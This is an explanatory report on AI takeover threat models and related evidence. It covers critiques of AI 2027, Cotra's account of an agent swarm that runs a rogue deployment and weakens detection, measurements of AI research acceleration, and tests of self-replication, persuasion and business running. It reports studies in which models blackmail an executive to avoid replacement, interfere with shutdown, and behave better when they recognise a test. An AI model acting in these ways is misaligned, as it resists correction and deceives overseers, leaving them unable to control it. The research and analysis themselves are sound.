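In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions the scenario's ending and leaves aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they were. In the same scenario, people can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that technology that advanced should also help them protect themselves.

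He considers three kinds of attack:

- **Biological weapons:** cleaner air, rapid detection of new diseases and stronger immune defences might together reduce the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold.
- **Hacking:** an AI that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's developer, who could fix them before releasing it.
- **Persuasion:** people could have an AI of their own, only slightly less capable than the persuader, to check what it tells them.

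Buterin argues that an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, though he does not expect a clean victory for humans. The defences would also require that Consensus-1 did not control all local security forces, could not disable everyone's systems at once, and had not convinced people they needed no protection.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack. But he argues that no such rival exists in the scenario, because nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal to people and the leading companies absorb or defeat their competitors. The misaligned AIs would therefore develop most of the new defences themselves. They could run many impressive safety projects while neglecting the ones that might stop them. A country that kept hackers out of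 its power grid would still have to defeat Consensus-1's robot army.

Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be messier, and could look more like a war than a single successful strike.

In his reply, he acknowledged that the race ending does not really discuss OpenBrain's American competitors and said he imagined that they would merge. This assumption makes the ending more consistent, but it was not in the scenario. Getting ahead of rivals is one of the seven steps, and he explained part of how it happened only in the comments.

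They also disagreed about how large a lead the AI would need. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, which he considered unlikely. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, replied that building large-scale infrastructure takes years, so a six-month delay might not matter much. Davidson also proposed a way to catch an AI that neglected defence, which was to ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and check whether the AI had left out any good ones. He doubted that OpenBrain would make the effort.

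Having several powerful AIs might not help if all were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argued that they could overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of the AIs would side with people, since people could offer deals backed by the law. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that humans would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources.

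Buterin's hopes therefore depend largely on at least one very capable AI working for people. The exception is defences that people install before any AI can interfere with them. Kokotajlo agrees that people would have more opportunity to install these if superhuman AI took longer to arrive.

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. The project made the competition closer because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

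### Takeover from inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra describes a route to takeover in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an August 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She wrote it after helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Compared with the cheating that researchers had seen in models six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her impression of how much worse the agents' behaviour had become, not an estimate of the chance of a takeover.

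In Cotra's account, the AI is a "swarm", a large group of a company's own agents working together. The agents start with access to the company's computers and set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of them run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible. The swarm brings in newer, more capable models, tries to give them its own goals, and weakens the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company keeps supplying compute and handing over more work. Eventually the swarm controls the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend completely on those models, which could let the swarm seize "hard power".

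A reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a takeover would happen and listed seven possibilities, including advanced nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, a robot coup, biological or nuclear weapons, and people simply giving AIs everything they needed. The reader thought most of these would not be available within six months.

On 30 August, Cotra expanded the explanation in her post in response to questions. Another reader then pointed out that her six-month forecast was for agents capable of establishing a rogue deployment, not for a takeover, and listed the steps from one to the other. A reply to this summary concluded that the hard power would probably be nuclear, though Cotra's post does not say this.

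The expanded post explains how a hidden group of agents might grow, but it devotes only one sentence to the seizure of hard power and says little about opposition. Cotra points out that the agents in the incident were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators, and that future agents could hide better. But a large rogue deployment would use compute that somebody was paying for, and an outside auditor might notice it even if the company's own monitoring failed. Cotra also does not explain what rival companies and their AIs would be doing while the group grew.

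### How fully each account explains the steps

The five accounts generally explain the early steps more fully than the later ones. A step is explained if the author gives specific reasons why it would happen, sketched if the author gives only a general reason, and asserted if the author gives no reason.

| Step | Bostrom | Christiano | *AI 2027* | Sable | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflicting goal | Argued elsewhere in the book | Explained | Explained | Explained | Sketched |
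| 2. Abilities | Sketched | Asserted | Explained | Sketched | Asserted |
| 3. Resources | Sketched | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| 4. Surviving shutdown | Sketched | Explained | Explained | Explained | Sketched |
| 5. Getting ahead of rivals | Sketched | Not covered | Explained for China only | Sketched | Not covered |
| 6. Defeating opposition | Asserted | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Asserted |
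| 7. Keeping control | Asserted | Asserted | Sketched | Sketched | Not covered |

In all five scenarios, the AI succeeds mainly because people do not organise in time. They may not know what is happening, may trust the AI, or may depend on it too much to give it up. This could be realistic, since coup plotters also try to win with little fighting. But none of the scenarios shows in detail how an AI would defeat several governments that understood the danger and acted together. The clearest organised challenge is in *AI 2027*, where a committee hears the evidence against Agent-4 and decides not to stop it.

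Yudkowsky and Soares give the most thought to what an AI would need while it still depended on people. *AI 2027* also replaces human workers with robots before the final attack. Christiano and Cotra do not explain who would maintain the power stations and chip factories after a takeover.

### What a detailed story can show

To write a complete story, an author must answer questions that they could skip in a general argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. Because their ending was concrete, Buterin could criticise specific parts of it, and Kokotajlo stated an assumption about rivals in response.

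As with the seven steps, each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If ten events each have a 70 percent chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 2.8 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Resources for Part II*, part of their book's online supplement, and say that their scenario "isn't a prediction". Christiano also writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

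Added detail can make a story feel more convincing. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable would have become superintelligent almost at once, but thought readers would find a story that moved too quickly less plausible. How believable a scenario feels is therefore a poor guide to how likely its author thinks it is.

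They predict only the ending. They compare humanity to someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far better than any person. Stockfish will predictably win, even though nobody can predict its exact moves. Many different routes could make a takeover likely even if each were improbable. For example, twenty routes with a 2.8 percent chance each would have a combined chance of 56 percent if no two could happen together.

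But the routes may share a requirement. If every route needs a misaligned AI that its developers fail to stop in time, and the chance of that is 20 percent, the combined chance cannot exceed 20 percent, however many routes there are. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely sympathetic review, makes the related objection that the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk.

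The chess comparison also leaves out differences in starting position. Stockfish begins each game with as many pieces as its opponent, and a strong player who started with enough extra pieces could beat it. An AI might begin with very few resources, running on computers that its opponents own. The prediction that it would win therefore depends on whether its greater ability could make up for this disadvantage.

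The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan we could devise. Bostrom similarly wrote that we should not expect its plan to have flaws that people today could foresee. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ruling out one weapon makes humanity safe. But anyone who dismisses a particular plan's flaws for this reason must also disregard its strengths, so the case then rests on how far the AI's abilities exceed ours.

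### How *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 turned out

A scenario with dates and numbers can also be partly tested before it ends. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their forecasts with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised the figure to about 75 percent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

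Some measures were much further behind the forecasts than others. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score rose to 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The scenario also predicted that leading companies would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it around October. But OpenAI's annualised revenue rose to about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion, and growth in compute was mostly on pace.

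The overall figure also depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 percent in February, but they considered this a worse indicator.

*AI 2027* places superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 65 percent of that pace, superintelligence would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would take 44 months and arrive around the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the date from mid-2029 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

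According to the AI Futures Project, when the scenario was published its authors thought 2027, the year in the title, was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that could match people at most mental work. Their median forecasts were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035.

The grades mainly cover technical progress, money and compute, which affect how soon an AI might gain the abilities and resources for a takeover. They provide almost no evidence about whether an oversight committee would ignore warnings, whether American and Chinese AIs would cooperate against people, or whether armed forces would hand over control of their weapons.

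## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

How soon AI could start improving itself faster than people can react depends partly on how much it already helps with AI research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

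### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

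Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. METR could tell readers that it had seen estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, for example, but not what they showed. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

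Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

### How the index works

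The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. Simply averaging benchmark scores would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index instead assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

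score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73 percent, one 30 points above should score 95 percent, and one 40 points above should score 98 percent. The method can also compare two models that never took the same test, by using the scores of other models that link the tests.

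The example also shows why easy benchmarks are a problem. The last 10 points of ability raise the score by only 3 percentage points, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference. METR notes that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly close to this point.

Anthropic's version may also measure a slightly different mix of abilities. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's version.

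### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A rate 1.9 times as high would be about 27 points a year.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It accounts for chance variation under one method of analysis, but other reasonable methods gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned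 to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR's overall conclusion that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 2 also draws on unpublished evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published measurements make some acceleration likely, but on their own they do not establish that the pace of progress has doubled.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing so much to AI are redacted, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement.

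Anthropic's own figures were similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

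Faster progress would give people less time to prepare for a takeover attempt. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with clear answers, and progress in strategy or political persuasion could be much slower.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to estimate how much AI alone had accelerated progress. The old pace counts as 1, and the new pace of 1.9 adds 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of that increase, the calculation is:

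1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore put the acceleration due to AI at about 1.7. Both inputs are uncertain, and other values that fit METR's findings give quite different answers:

| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
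| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.9 |

The two inputs also cover slightly different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80 percent applies to the current acceleration. If progress sped up during the year, AI's current contribution could be larger than 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events in general were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

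The group then changed its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company would rather have such systems and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

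One of their methods projects AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which ideas to test, along a straight line and gives a date of July or September 2027. Another projects employees' own reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The group also has a detailed simulation of AI progress. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and the median date in these was February 2027. It was later if they also assumed an acceleration of only 1.2 in May.

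METR's study is good evidence that the earlier forecasts were too slow, but it is less useful for choosing a new date. If a simulation gives an event a 4 percent chance, only 400 of every 10,000 simulated futures contain it. Those 400 may share unusual assumptions that happen to produce rapid progress later, even if the real acceleration had another cause. METR explored several explanations for the simulation's failure without reaching a firm conclusion. The forecasting methods also rely on much of the same information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

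In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many people should have shortened their timelines earlier. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the date considerably.

### How much research AI can do alone

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic, however, described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. AI can speed up research a great deal before it reaches that point. A researcher with a good idea may need days to write the code, run the experiment and fix whatever goes wrong. An AI that does this work in an hour speeds up research even if it does not produce good ideas.

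Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If the remaining work includes choosing research directions and noticing when a result is wrong, it may be much harder to automate than the first 26 percent.

### Why measures of speed-up disagree

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers and programmers range from almost nothing to more than tenfold, partly because they measure different things.

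The amount of code is the easiest to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines a day as they had in earlier years. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Coding is also only part of the job. METR (2026) published a calculation that allows for this:

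gain in research output = M^β

If researchers produce M times as much code, and coding used to take up a share β of their time, their output rises by a factor of M^β. For example, if M is 8 and β is one half, output rises 2.8-fold. This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. If only a quarter of it is, M is effectively 2 and output rises 1.4-fold.

In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees estimated that AI made them about four times as productive on average. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that if this were literally true, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Shortly before the survey, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside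 estimate that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour instead of one, but only two are useful. Chart-making is ten times as fast, but the value of that hour has only doubled. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. That month, METR also concluded that an earlier staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

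Researchers can avoid relying on people's impressions by running a controlled trial, in which they randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task and compare how long the tasks take. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. In February 2026, it reported newer results equivalent to a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR (2026) considered this a likely lower bound because developers had become reluctant to do some tasks without AI, and the keenest AI users were less likely to take part at all. The participants also lacked the internal models and large compute budgets of a leading AI company.

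Overall progress is a separate measure because it depends on compute as well as people. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

1. **Better software must make up the whole increase.** Suppose that software and training compute have contributed equally to progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. If each used to add 1 unit a year, software must now add 3 to raise the total from 2 to 4.
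2. **Researchers also need compute for experiments.** If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the desired increase. Tripling software progress would take nine times as much labour.
3. **Ideas become harder to find.** After several months of faster progress, keeping up the new pace takes still more.

With other values in the first step, Cotra's estimate ranges from about four to nine times before the third step and is roughly ten times after it. The latter figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from the newest internal models, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If compute accounted for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the second step would use the cube instead of the square, and the range before the third step would become 8 to 27 times.

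| Measure | Speed-up | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 | More code may not mean more useful work |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | 4 in April, later about 12 | People may misjudge the gain |
| METR's trial, reported in February | 1.04 to 1.2 | Keen AI users are less likely to take part |
| Overall progress at Anthropic | 1.9 | Benchmarks are imperfect and AI is not the only cause |

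The first three figures describe work by people with AI tools, and the last describes the models a whole company produces. A twelvefold gain in labour could therefore be consistent with a 1.9-fold gain in progress.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

AI could cause most of an acceleration in research without being able to sustain it. If a new coding agent doubled a company's rate of progress, and the next agent only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress would stay at twice the old rate. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each new agent would have to more than offset that difficulty, even without extra staff or compute.

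The reported twelvefold gain may be too small to make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive, but that figure is for a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Each further point raises the requirement by about 15 percent, so if the newest internal models are five points better, the requirement would be about 24-fold.

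AI progress has also accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) again linked acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. A new way of training models can therefore nearly double the pace for a time. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the latest increase came on top of most of that earlier one. It could have a similar cause.

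Cotra argues that a reasonable default is to expect the gains to compound, as better AI speeds up researchers more and more. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This makes continued acceleration a serious possibility. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, and a company whose compute is still growing may not run into the shortages that would slow it if that growth stopped.

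Companies already have some of the data needed to settle how far AI speeds up AI research. They could publish how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability each quarter, along with their staff numbers and the compute they use for experiments. Outsiders could then see whether software progress was speeding up by more than the extra people and compute would explain. Anthropic has started to publish part of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute. Similar figures from its competitors would show whether the acceleration was limited to Anthropic.

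Experiments would give better evidence of cause. A company could randomly assign research teams either its newest model or last year's and give them the same compute. People who did not know which model each team had used would then judge the results. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gain from each generation to the next was growing fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research.

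## Laboratory tests of abilities and behaviour

Speeding up AI research is one ability an AI might need to take over. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can earn money, persuade people and copy themselves to other computers, which could help a system gain resources or survive being shut down. In other experiments, they have studied how models behave when their goals conflict with what the people in charge want.

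### Earning money in simulated shops

An AI that lost its developer's support would have to pay for its own compute, and Backlund and Petersson (2025) note that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require an AI to acquire capital. Their paper, *Vending-Bench*, tested whether AI agents could run a simulated vending machine business. The two founded Andon Labs, a startup that studies agents by putting them in charge of businesses.

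The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate its machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and arranges restocking, while other software simulates the suppliers, customers and physical work. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them all correctly for months.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A human volunteer, who played once for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst result was $476, less than it started with. In one run it tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, decided the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when it kept being charged the daily fee. Every model had runs that went wrong, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up.

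A harder version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Futurism reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. That is about 18 percent of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

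*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models a larger business to run, with 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. It based customer demand on sales records from real machines. For comparison, a program that followed fixed rules for ordering and pricing finished the 180 simulated days with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models made money but never beat it.

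Many of the mistakes were mundane. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of the products were not selling at all. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to send someone to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning. Changing conditions may explain some of this slowdown, but the pattern gives little sign that the models were learning from experience.

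### Running real shops

Real customers can behave in ways that a simulation's designers did not expect. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave Claudius better software for tracking customers and costs. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything, which was among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks became rare. Adding a second AI as Claudius's boss helped much less, because the boss approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

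Claudius was still easy to manipulate. It was ready to make a contract for onions until an employee pointed out that it was against the law. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal staff test the shop, one of them invented a company rule and persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero (FlowingData, *AI vending machine gets tested*, 2025).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI agents. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit. This may be partly because it is hard to make money from an office vending machine. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could do much better (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

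In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona advertised for staff, arranged electricity and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee attributed these mistakes to Mona's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders. By mid-May, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

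A San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna has also lost money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 in about five months. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

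New shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not run similar human-run shops for comparison. A shop is also an odd business for an AI, which could do paid programming without stock, rent or staff. The losses are therefore weak evidence that AI cannot support itself, though they are better evidence that agents have trouble keeping track of a business for months and dealing with people who try to cheat them.

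Even the best simulated result, Claude Opus 5's profit of about $10,700 in a year, would not buy much power. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Thousands of copies would not necessarily earn thousands of times as much, because they would soon compete for the same customers.

### Winning human help

Most takeover scenarios require an AI to influence people, at least until robots can do physical work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

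*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, describes an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 21 points.

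Secrecy may not have made the difference, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and people may have heard few of its arguments. But the trial is evidence against the idea that AI could quietly change a population's views through everyday use. An AI would probably persuade more people by arguing openly, but then they would know that it was trying to persuade them.

Changing someone's opinion or getting a donation is much easier than persuading that person to break the law or betray an employer. No ethical trial could fully test whether an AI could persuade people to do such things. Average effects may also be a poor guide, because an AI might need only a few unusually willing people in useful positions.

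An AI system could also pay people to help it. The AI systems Mona and Luna both found staff who would work for an AI. But hired workers still use their own judgement. One of Luna's clerks sometimes ignores its instructions because following them would leave the shop floor unattended. He described his job as almost running the store himself while an AI goes through a checklist.

### Copying themselves to other computers

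Shutting down an AI is harder if copies are running elsewhere. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests self-replication with 20 groups of tasks across four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a working copy and keeping it running.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which is much easier than succeeding reliably. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

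1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50 percent when p is only about 7 percent. The score also doesn't measure whether a model could complete all the tasks in sequence, because RepliBench tested them separately.

Models soon improved, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave success rates above 60 percent for two leading models on its self-replication tests. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that AI agents had completed the whole process in an undefended test network.

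AI companies have meanwhile given this ability less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI moved it to a category that does not delay a model's release, and that Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

Each copy of an AI needs compute, and the owner of that compute may notice it is missing. The copy also starts without money, customers or authority. Self-replication could therefore make an AI much harder to shut down without making it powerful.

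### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of experiments by Lynch and colleagues on 16 leading models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model manages email for a fictional company and has a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace the model with a system that has a different goal. The researchers recorded how often each model threatened to expose the affair to avoid being replaced.

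| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Lynch and colleagues also varied the goal and the threat of replacement separately. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, which almost disappeared when both were absent. Telling the models not to harm people or misuse personal information made the behaviour much less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had seen no similar behaviour in real use.

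The earlier blackmail tests were deliberately designed to give models few acceptable ways to protect their goals. In the 2025 paper *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Francesca Gomez gave ten models a way to raise concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from about 39 percent to about 1 percent, which suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the lack of alternatives. This is not a complete solution, because an AI whose concerns were rejected would face the original choice again.

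Newer models behave better in this kind of test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found much less misaligned behaviour than in earlier models. However, Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, and it behaved unusually well after saying so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published later, describes how the company reduced agentic misalignment through training.

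### Accepting shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when the instructions told them to allow it. The highest rate was 97 percent of runs. The rate varied greatly with how clearly the researchers worded the instruction, where they placed it and whether they told the model that it would never run again.

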